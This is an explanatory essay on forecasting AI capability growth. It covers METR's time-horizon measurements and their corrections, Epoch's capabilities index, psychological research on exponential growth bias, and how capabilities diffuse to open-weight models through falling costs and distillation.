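By early 2026, METR had too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its set took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. No task took longer than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the set nearly saturated.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, Cotra (2026) gives the 95% range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper figure is 3.6 doublings above the lower one, which is more than a year of growth at a four-month doubling time. The estimate of 12 hours is therefore weak evidence of whether the model was ahead of the trend, on it or behind it.

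METR also found that its fitting procedure mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a curve that is too shallow crosses the 50% line too far to the right, so their horizons were overstated. METR effectively removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. That is about a third of one doubling, and the longest horizons have doubled about six times since 2024, so the correction hardly alters the trend.

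Other choices matter more. METR (2026), in a review of its modelling assumptions that March, tried a range of alternatives on Opus 4.6:

- Other reasonable curves lower its horizon by up to about 35%.
- Leaving out the tasks that are publicly available lowers it by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of machine-learning tasks accounts for nearly all of this. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.
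- Allowing for errors in the task lengths lowers it by perhaps 25 to 40%. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so METR has probably overestimated the length of its longest tasks.

In one of the tests, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 even though its performance on easy tasks had improved. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curves predict success on unseen tasks better than a single logistic shape does, but they depend on the same few long tasks.

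Most of these corrections lower the estimate, so 12 hours is more likely too high than too low. But even a 40% reduction is only about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of growth at a doubling time of four months. A government that takes two years to respond gains little from correcting the estimate.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that the series ended with this model. METR introduced new tasks in a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

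### A wider index, and a faster pace at one company

METR's tasks come mostly from software. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks from different fields in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time. The index can compare two models tested on different benchmarks if a third model was tested on both.

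Nguyen and Fithian see METR's method as an application of the same theory, with difficulty tied to human working time. Epoch doesn't tie difficulty to working time, so it can include almost any benchmark, but its points have no everyday meaning. In models of this kind, each additional point of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given question (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a fixed factor. In METR's formula, each doubling of the time horizon also multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A straight line on Epoch's index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, and doesn't mean that AI progress is merely linear.

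Epoch's analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In Epoch's later figures, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. This is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch gives for the whole period since September 2024.

Growth may have sped up further inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August to October 2026 with access to data on unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speedup was 1.9-fold (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).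 METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in developing new AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

If the growth rate doubles, a one-year delay in responding allows as much growth as a two-year delay did before. The claim of faster growth is therefore important, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement.

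### Has growth already slowed?

Ge and colleagues published the strongest challenge to the exponential in February 2026. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's data, with an inflection point on 6 June 2025. Their curve typically misses the 15 models' horizons by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But measuring the error in minutes favours a curve fitted in minutes, and they acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair.

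The curve also predicts a ceiling, which can be checked against later models. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The leading models released on either side of that date, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the original tasks, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, already had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on those tasks, but the range ran from under two hours to 21 hours, so this estimate is weak evidence by itself. Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the curve. Its estimated horizon on the newer tasks was about 720 minutes, and the bottom of its range was 318 minutes. The newer tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same percentage gives about 310 minutes, which is still slightly below 318. The single logistic curve has therefore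 almost certainly failed.

Ge and colleagues' two-component model, which combines two logistic curves, is harder to dismiss. Its formula for the horizon is

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where d is the release date, b is the ability of the underlying language model and r is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of the two contributions, and r counts only for models that have had this training. Fitted to METR's data, b passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and r on 6 June 2026.

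They also prove a general result about products of staggered logistic curves. In the simplest version, every component starts growing at the same exponential rate, so the product grows fastest at first and slows each time a component flattens. This version doesn't match the acceleration that METR and Epoch measured after 2024. The fitted version can match it, because the reasoning term doesn't apply to earlier models and may then grow at its own, faster rate.

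The fitted two-component model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026. After that, the exponential keeps climbing and the two-component model levels off. METR's original series ended in May, two months before the forecasts diverge, when an AI model had already reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. The series therefore provides little basis for choosing between the two forecasts.

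The evidence since then suggests that growth has not plateaued. Epoch's best score kept rising at its usual pace into September 2026. METR's November update added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially. But a few months of data can't rule out a slowdown that begins slightly later than Ge and colleagues estimated.

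Further growth would not refute their general idea either, since a third component could always have taken over. The question then is whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming. Ge and colleagues say that answering this requires knowledge of the field. METR's curve can't be used to answer it, because a fitted exponential assumes that whatever has kept growth going will continue.

### From tests to real work

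Even if exponential growth were measured perfectly, it might hold only for tasks that are easy to test. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a program, while most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and results that somebody has to judge. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically.

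The way companies train models probably widens this gap. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success, works best where a computer can check the answer. Automatic tests also need tasks that a computer can check, so they tend to measure AI where it improves fastest. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

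The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart, and forecasts that extend it, badly overstate both what AI can do in practice and how fast it is improving. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. He writes that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

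OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. When fitted with the type of curve METR uses, these rates imply that the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, was about 50 minutes in March and two to three hours in October.

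That level is far below METR's. Mythos Preview had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks by May, so real research at OpenAI in October lagged the test results by more than a year, ignoring differences between the companies' models. But the implied doubling time is four to five months, close to that on METR's tests. Naam's slower growth rate is based on a stricter success rate and a shorter period.

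If AI's performance on real work always lags its test results by the same factor, the exponential trend still holds and people have about a year longer to respond. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam believes, the doubling times from tests are too short for planning. Seven months of data from one company can't settle which is right. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks its researchers chose to hand over.

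Results also vary widely around the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, although it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. A test therefore predicts some dangers better than others. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, much like one of METR's tasks, whereas choosing a promising research direction requires the kind of judgment that models still do poorly on.

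## Why people underestimate exponential growth

People can know exactly how fast something is growing and still badly misjudge where it will end up. They usually guess too low, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first psychological experiment on it in 1975, using figures for rising pollution. They found that people do continue such a series as an exponential, but with much too small an exponent. If the series follows y = e^(bx), people continue it as though it followed

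y = α · e^(βbx)

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that people typically projected growth using less than 0.2 of the true exponent (β) and scaled the result up slightly or not at all (α was 1 or slightly more). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, someone who sees a quantity double every year expects it to double every five years. After ten years, they expect it to be four times its original size, when it is actually 1,024 times.

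"Extrapolation of Exponential Time Series Is Not Enhanced by Having More Data Points" (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) found that people did not predict exponential growth any better when they saw more data points. In an epidemic, a second week of case counts lets a statistician estimate the growth rate much more precisely, but someone who judges by eye may learn little from it.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists increasingly cited the 1975 experiment. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) argues that the experiment was seriously flawed and that researchers had carried its errors forward for decades. Later experiments with other designs also found the bias, but the very low values of β deserve some caution.

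### A formula for the bias

Economists took up the idea with Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*. At an interest rate i, money grows by a factor of (1 + i)^t in t years. In their model, a biased person perceives this factor as

(1 + i)^((1 − θ)t)

Here θ measures the bias. Someone with θ = 0 judges growth correctly, and someone with θ = 1 sees no growth. This is Wagenaar and Sagaria's model with α = 1 and β = 1 − θ. In this model, a biased person behaves as if the doubling time were T/(1 − θ) instead of T.

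Suppose a quantity doubles every four months:

| θ | Doubling time the person perceives | Growth expected in one year | Growth expected in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 0.25 | 5.3 months | 4.8 times | 23 times |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 0.8 | 20 months | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |

Suppose a quantity grows from 5% to 40% of a dangerous level during a year's delay. A planner with θ = 0.5, who expects only the square root of the true growth factor, prepares for just 14%. The error grows with the delay, so the bias does the most harm where institutions are slowest.

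The formula has a weakness. After a single year, interest has not yet compounded, but the formula still has biased people underestimating the growth. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, use a mixture of correct compounding and simple interest instead:

w · (1 + i)^t + (1 − w) · (1 + i · t)

In a representative American sample, about a third of people ignored compounding altogether, even though they had a financial incentive to answer correctly. A simple graphical aid did not reduce the bias.

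The bias seems to affect how people manage their own money. Levy and Tasoff found that more biased people had accumulated fewer assets, and Stango and Zinman found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones. These are correlations, so other differences between people could explain part of them.

People guess low even when told that the growth rate is fixed, so expecting growth to level off can't be the whole explanation. That expectation might still be sensible, because most things that grow exponentially do level off eventually. For his dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) told 455 Americans that a bank would pay a fixed return on one dollar and asked them to estimate, without a calculator, how much they would have after 20 and 40 years. At 10% a year, 61% of them guessed too low for 20 years and 79% for 40 years. At 50% a year,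 the shares were 98% and 100%. For 10% over 20 years, the median error was $3.73, which is exactly the error of someone who forgets compounding and answers $3.

### Guessing the number of Covid-19 cases

The coronavirus pandemic let psychologists test whether people underestimate exponential growth when it is real and many people are worried about it. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans from the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the total number of US cases on each day from 17 to 21 March. On average, their estimates rose in nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%.

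The participants overestimated the number of cases on the first three days and underestimated it only on the last two, so they did not think the virus was rare. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, and they also gave higher numbers for the early days. Researchers who asked only how many cases there were would have missed that people underestimated the growth.

In the second study, Lammers and colleagues warned half the participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and told them that US cases were doubling every three days. This group gave more accurate curves and supported social distancing more strongly (p = 0.019). However, the other group may not have known the doubling rate, so the stronger support could have come from learning that fact rather than from thinking more clearly about growth.

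The third study avoids this difficulty. All participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. Half of them first had to estimate four intermediate values, three days apart. Participants who did so made final forecasts 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number, and were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). Since both groups had the same information, doing the calculation seems to have changed some minds. But Lammers and colleagues measured support immediately afterwards, not later behavior, and the p-values do not show how much support increased.

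### Growth rates, doubling times and deadlines

On 25 and 26 March 2020, Schonger and Sele presented 459 non-STEM students in Switzerland with a hypothetical epidemic that had 974 cases (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Cases would grow by 26% a day without countermeasures, doubling every three days, and by 9% a day with them, doubling every eight days.

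Schonger and Sele divided the students at random into four groups. Two groups learned the growth rate and two the doubling time. Within each pair, one group estimated numbers of cases and the other estimated lengths of time. The table gives the median answers, with the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it in brackets:

| Question | Correct answer | Students told the growth rate | Students told the doubling time |
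|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days until 1 million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days until 1 million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
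| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Doubling times probably help people estimate exponential growth because they need less arithmetic. Someone told that cases double every three days can count ten doublings in a month, while a rate of 26% a day requires thirty multiplications.

Stango and Zinman's formula can turn these medians into values of θ. For fast growth, θ is about 0.61 among students told the growth rate, who answered as if cases doubled every 7.6 days, and about 0.20 among those told the doubling time. For slow growth, the figures are 0.37 and slightly below zero, respectively. The bias therefore varies with the speed of growth and the wording of the problem, and similar students can be far off or nearly right.

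The third row matters most for policy, because governments usually choose between faster and slower growth rather than between growth and none. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a later paper on the two groups that estimated cases, compared each student's estimate of cases avoided with the difference between that student's two forecasts. When students estimated cases avoided first, a regression put their answers at only about 37% of that difference among those who knew the growth rate, and 14% among those who knew the doubling time. People undervalue a countermeasure even by the standard of their own forecasts, though the gap was much smaller when the students made the two forecasts first.

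Students' estimates were far better when they were asked about time rather than case numbers. The medians overstate the improvement somewhat, because when cases double every three days, a tenfold error in cases is an error of only ten days. But the share of students who underestimated also fell sharply, and that share doesn't depend on the units. "How long do we have?" is also the more useful question for anyone planning a response, because they can compare the answer directly with the response lag.

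Knowing about the bias did little to protect students from it. In the two groups that estimated cases, 83% and 91% of the students thought that most others had guessed too low.

### Reading a chart

Exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so people can extend it with a ruler. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers charts of the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. The case axis was linear on some charts and logarithmic on others. It ended either at 1,000 cases, which suited the data, or at 10,000, as if the chart also had to fit a larger outbreak elsewhere.

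When epidemics grew by an average of 31% a day, people made nearly correct forecasts from logarithmic charts and clearly lower ones from linear charts. For the fastest epidemics, they did worst with a linear axis that reached 10,000, because it made the early growth look almost flat. Newspapers made this kind of chart in March 2020 whenever they plotted a country with a recent outbreak next to Italy.

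Logarithmic charts can make trends easier to compare but values harder to read. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, analysed the answers of 95 students in Vilnius who saw the same three epidemics on either a logarithmic or a linear scale. With the logarithmic chart, 96% correctly identified which of two countries a third would come to resemble, compared with 60% with the linear one. But only 42% could read a value off the logarithmic chart, compared with 86% for the linear one. About half of those who saw the logarithmic chart thought that two equal-looking steps meant equal numbers of new cases.

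A logarithmic chart of AI progress can also lead people to underestimate growth. Experts read a straight line on the chart as steady doubling, but many other readers will see a quantity that rises by the same modest amount each year.

### Refusing an unwelcome forecast

People may also work out where growth leads and then refuse to believe it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning: people's wishes influence what they conclude. *Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) examines it alongside exponential growth bias in judgements about AI. The study included two experiments with several hundred Americans, according to the University of Kansas announcement *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*. Participants underestimated AI's abilities and rejected unpleasant consequences of its growth, even when they had predicted the growth rate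 themselves.

The announcement also accidentally illustrates the bias. It gives the value of a penny doubled 64 times as "more than 184 billion dollars", but the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

One of the six online studies in Meikle's earlier dissertation tested whether people knew what AI could already do. In September 2017, he asked 213 Americans when computers would be able to do 12 tasks, or when they had first done them. Meikle judged that computers had already done four of these, including beating a professional at poker and identifying types of cancer. The median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5% and 15% of people answered "never". This shows that many people didn't know what AI could already do, but not that they had underestimated exponential growth. Someone who hadn't heard about a poker tournament could make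 the same mistake if AI were improving linearly.

Another study comes closer to separating whether people see what exponential growth implies from whether they accept it. Meikle asked 802 people how the intelligence of computers compared with that of humans, and how fast computers were improving each year. He then calculated what their answers implied for 50 years later and asked how much they agreed with the result. For example, if humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and computers improve by 50% a year, then in 50 years computers will be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Half the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

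On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.54 for chimpanzees and 4.29 for humans, a gap of about 0.16 standard deviations. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.89 and 4.31, a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. The effect is modest, and the comparison is imperfect because people chose their own starting points and the two groups may have faced different final numbers.

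In a further study, 639 people rated their agreement with statements about the year 2060, such as that computers would be able to do most of the tasks humans can do today. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the plain statements, 4.15 when they added a pleasant consequence such as freedom to pursue one's passions, and 3.66 when they added an unpleasant one such as mass unemployment. The pleasant consequences were additional claims too, yet they barely changed agreement, so the drop may not just reflect mass unemployment being less likely than the technology itself.

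Meikle expected people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth and their resistance to unwelcome news to reinforce each other. In a study of 909 participants, he varied how fast AI would take on jobs and whether it would help workers or replace them. People were less willing to accept bad outcomes than good ones (4.09 against 3.48), and less willing to accept the result of rapid exponential growth than that of slow linear growth. But unwelcome news did not make the effect of the growth rate significantly larger. As far as this study shows, the two effects add together. A better chart can therefore correct people's estimates of growth without making them more willing to accept bad news.

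The dissertation predates chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the 2024 paper predates the systems now in use, so neither measures what people who work with today's AI believe. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports two preregistered German studies that also found that attitudes to AI cause motivated reasoning, but the reasoning was about governments' use of AI rather than forecasts.

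Wishful thinking can also produce forecasts that are too high. If people more readily believe in growth when they like the expected result, founders and investors who hope for rapid progress may believe in it too easily.

### Do experts share the bias?

Mathematical training does less than one might expect to stop people from underestimating exponential growth. In the Vilnius experiment, computer science students initially did no better than foreign-language students, but they learned more from a short lesson given to both groups.

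But experts need not rely on intuition. Meikle cites the Human Genome Project, whose scientists set out in 1990 to transcribe the human genome in 15 years, although they had transcribed only one ten-thousandth of it the year before. They expected computing speed to grow exponentially, planned accordingly and finished in 13 years.

Meikle predicted that ordinary people would expect slower AI progress than experts did, but his survey showed no sign of this. He asked 388 Americans the same questions as two earlier surveys of AI researchers. The public's median date for an even chance of AI that could do most human jobs was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For an even chance that a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge must try to tell it from a person by written conversation, the dates were 2030 for the public and 2040 for the experts. However, Meikle lacked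 the data for a statistical test, and the experts had answered several years earlier, before much of the progress that the public had since heard about.

Some AI forecasts have clearly been too low. Meikle quotes a 2013 textbook on decision-making that described face recognition as far beyond the most powerful computers. Two years later, an AI system beat humans in an image-recognition contest. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported that benchmark results had exceeded what its typical expert expected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes the broader claim that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect.

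Other forecasts overestimated progress. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would account for 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said 2025 or 2030. In late 2026, that level is still far off. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055. Meikle took this as a sign that they underestimated progress, but it now looks like the better guess.

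In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. Progress was initially slower than predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Between 2025 and 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus also moved their expected date for "weakly general" AI, a single system that passes a short list of tests, further into the future, though their earlier forecast has not yet proved wrong.

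These examples are not a fair sample, because people remember striking failures in both directions. Russell's mistake was about use, and the experts' low forecasts were about capability, so the same person could easily make both mistakes. But this distinction doesn't explain every case, since *AI 2027* was also mainly about capability.

An expert can make a low forecast without having exponential growth bias. Someone who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart has compounded correctly but can still choose the wrong slope. If METR's trend since 2024 is right, an analyst who uses the slower trend since 2019 makes the same one-year forecast as someone who knows the right trend but has a θ of about 0.55. A lesson on compound growth would help only the second person, while the analyst needs better evidence about the growth rate.

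### When change comes to seem normal

In daily life, without a curve to look at, people judge change by comparing today with what they are used to, which also changes. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed more than two billion social media posts from the United States. People commented less on unusual temperatures after experiencing them repeatedly, and their idea of normal weather was based mostly on the weather two to eight years earlier. The temperatures still made their posts gloomier, so people commented less even though they had not got used to the effects.

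Steady exponential growth always looks the same to people whose sense of normal lags behind reality by a fixed time. If a quantity doubles every year and people compare it with its level two years earlier, it is always four times the normal level. The situation doesn't seem to be getting worse, even though each year adds more than all the previous years combined.

Experiments suggest that the form of the evidence affects how people judge a trend. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed some people a town's winter temperatures and others a record of whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both reflected the same warming trend, but those who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be greater. The lake record makes the change look sudden, because the lake used to freeze and no longer does.

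People also misjudge gradual change when they watch the wrong quantity. The amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises as long as emissions exceed what oceans and plants absorb, even if emissions are steady. *Reducing the Linear Perception of Nonlinearity* (Dutt and Gonzalez, 2011) describes how people assume that the amount follows the same curve as emissions, which would mean that steady emissions keep it steady.

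It is less certain that people become used to AI progress in the same way. People experience the weather every day, but many encounter a new AI system only when they choose to try one. Someone who uses each new version may barely notice the improvement, while someone who returns after two years may be astonished. Occasionally comparing current systems with one from several years ago would give both people the same fixed baseline.

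## How competing AI developers spread capabilities

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers. 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched its scores on several tests. R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Epoch AI's overview *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also gave away smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, released its first reasoning model a month after DeepSeek had made R1 available for free.

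In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b. It scores 141 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, about one point below o3-mini, which OpenAI had released that January. By then, according to Epoch, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were matching the performance of the most capable models within a year or less.

Other capabilities have spread similarly, though the order of the steps varies. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026), both open and closed models had effectively solved GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022.

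### Cheaper to copy, and more for the same money

A capability would spread even if nobody gave anything away. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this with two functions. One, f_h, converts the money i spent on training into computing operations, and the other, f_a, converts operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time, chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

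In this example, a large developer spends $100 million on each model and a small one spends $6.25 million. Training a model with capability X would cost $400 million today (year 0), and the cost of reaching any given level of performance halves every six months. The last two columns show the year-0 cost of the performance each developer can afford.

| Year | Cost of training a model with X | Large developer's model | Small developer's model |
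|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | $100 million | $6.25 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $400 million (has X) | $25 million |
| 2 | $25 million | $1.6 billion | $100 million |
| 3 | $6.25 million | $6.4 billion | $400 million (has X) |

The small developer gets X two years after the large one. By then, the large developer's model is worth 16 times as much in year-0 money, exactly the ratio at the start. An individual with $100,000 to spend gets X in year 6. In general:

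lag = halving time of the cost × log₂(ratio of the budgets)

The large developer therefore finds each new capability first, including the dangerous ones, and everyone else follows after a fixed delay.

Real training budgets grow over time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the large developer in the example doubled its spending every two years from year 1, it would reach the $6.4 billion level about five months sooner, and the small developer's lag would grow by the same amount.

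Small developers catch up with large ones on tasks where performance beyond a certain level is no longer useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer gives a developer a noticeable advantage on that task.

The model also leaves out most of the ways to gain access to an AI model without training one. Pilz and colleagues discuss several: customers can rent a model they could never train, a spy can steal one, and a developer can publish the weights. Once the weights are public, the cost of training no longer limits access, because anyone with the necessary hardware can download and run a copy.

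Shortcuts such as published methods and distillation seem to matter a great deal, because developers with less computing power catch up much sooner than their budgets alone would imply. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing to train as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If algorithms halve the computing needed every nine months, as one study of image recognition estimated, an elevenfold saving takes more than two and a half years. Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150, well within the margin of error. Epoch labels its computing estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and algorithms for language may improve faster than those for images. Still, the gap between the expected and actual lags is large enough to suggest that Moonshot had help from published methods, distillation or both, unless the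 test scores overstate its model's abilities.

### How fast costs fall

Estimates of the decline in cost disagree, partly because they measure different things. For training, Pilz and colleagues report these:

- Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost halved about every six months.
- Matching GPT-3 cost a tenth as much after two years, according to the company Mosaic, which means halving about every seven months.
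- The computing needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.
- A later analysis of image classifiers, with data up to 2022, found halving every nine months.

The last two figures measure operations and exclude the falling price of chips, so their halving times should be longer. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. Combined with algorithmic progress that halves the operations needed every nine months, this means cost halves every six and a half months, which is close to the first two figures. The 15-month and nine-month figures still disagree, although they describe nearly the same kind of program.

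The price of using a finished model is even harder to determine. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities. Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with the Anthropic models they roughly match on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

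So the price of similar skill fell 2.5-fold in one case and 45-fold in the other. Neither figure is a trend to extrapolate, because each compares one company's prices with another's. Frontier prices did not fall between the two Anthropic models. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either, though the newer model got further. Someone who tracked only the price of the best model would miss how much cheaper earlier abilities had become.

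### How far behind open-weight models are

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Edwards and Emberson of Epoch. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up even if it comes out ahead in only 5% of resampled versions of the data. If its estimated score has to be higher than the leading model's, the average lag is six months.

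The average difference in scores was 8 points. The frontier has been rising by 14 to 16 points a year, so 8 points is six or seven months of progress, which fits the stricter figure better. Epoch says the true gap may be wider, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and companies do not always release their best closed models.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so by its measure the gap has grown slightly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, uses other organisations' data to put the gap at four to eight months and says it had narrowed over two years.

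In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking gap between open-source models and the frontier on one popular index, which reached zero on 3 December. He didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months over the same period. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

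News reports from the preceding weeks disagree about whether the gap with the leading closed models is narrowing or widening. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* says it is narrowing, and reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicts that the lag of Chinese models, now three to six months, will grow to as much as nine. It cites tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and better defences against distillation, which many people believe Chinese companies have relied on, although several of the companies deny it. On the index it uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the leading closed model scored 65.

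Both reports can be right about their own evidence. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap hides which capabilities the open-weight models have. Someone worried about a particular danger needs to know how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in the capabilities that create it.

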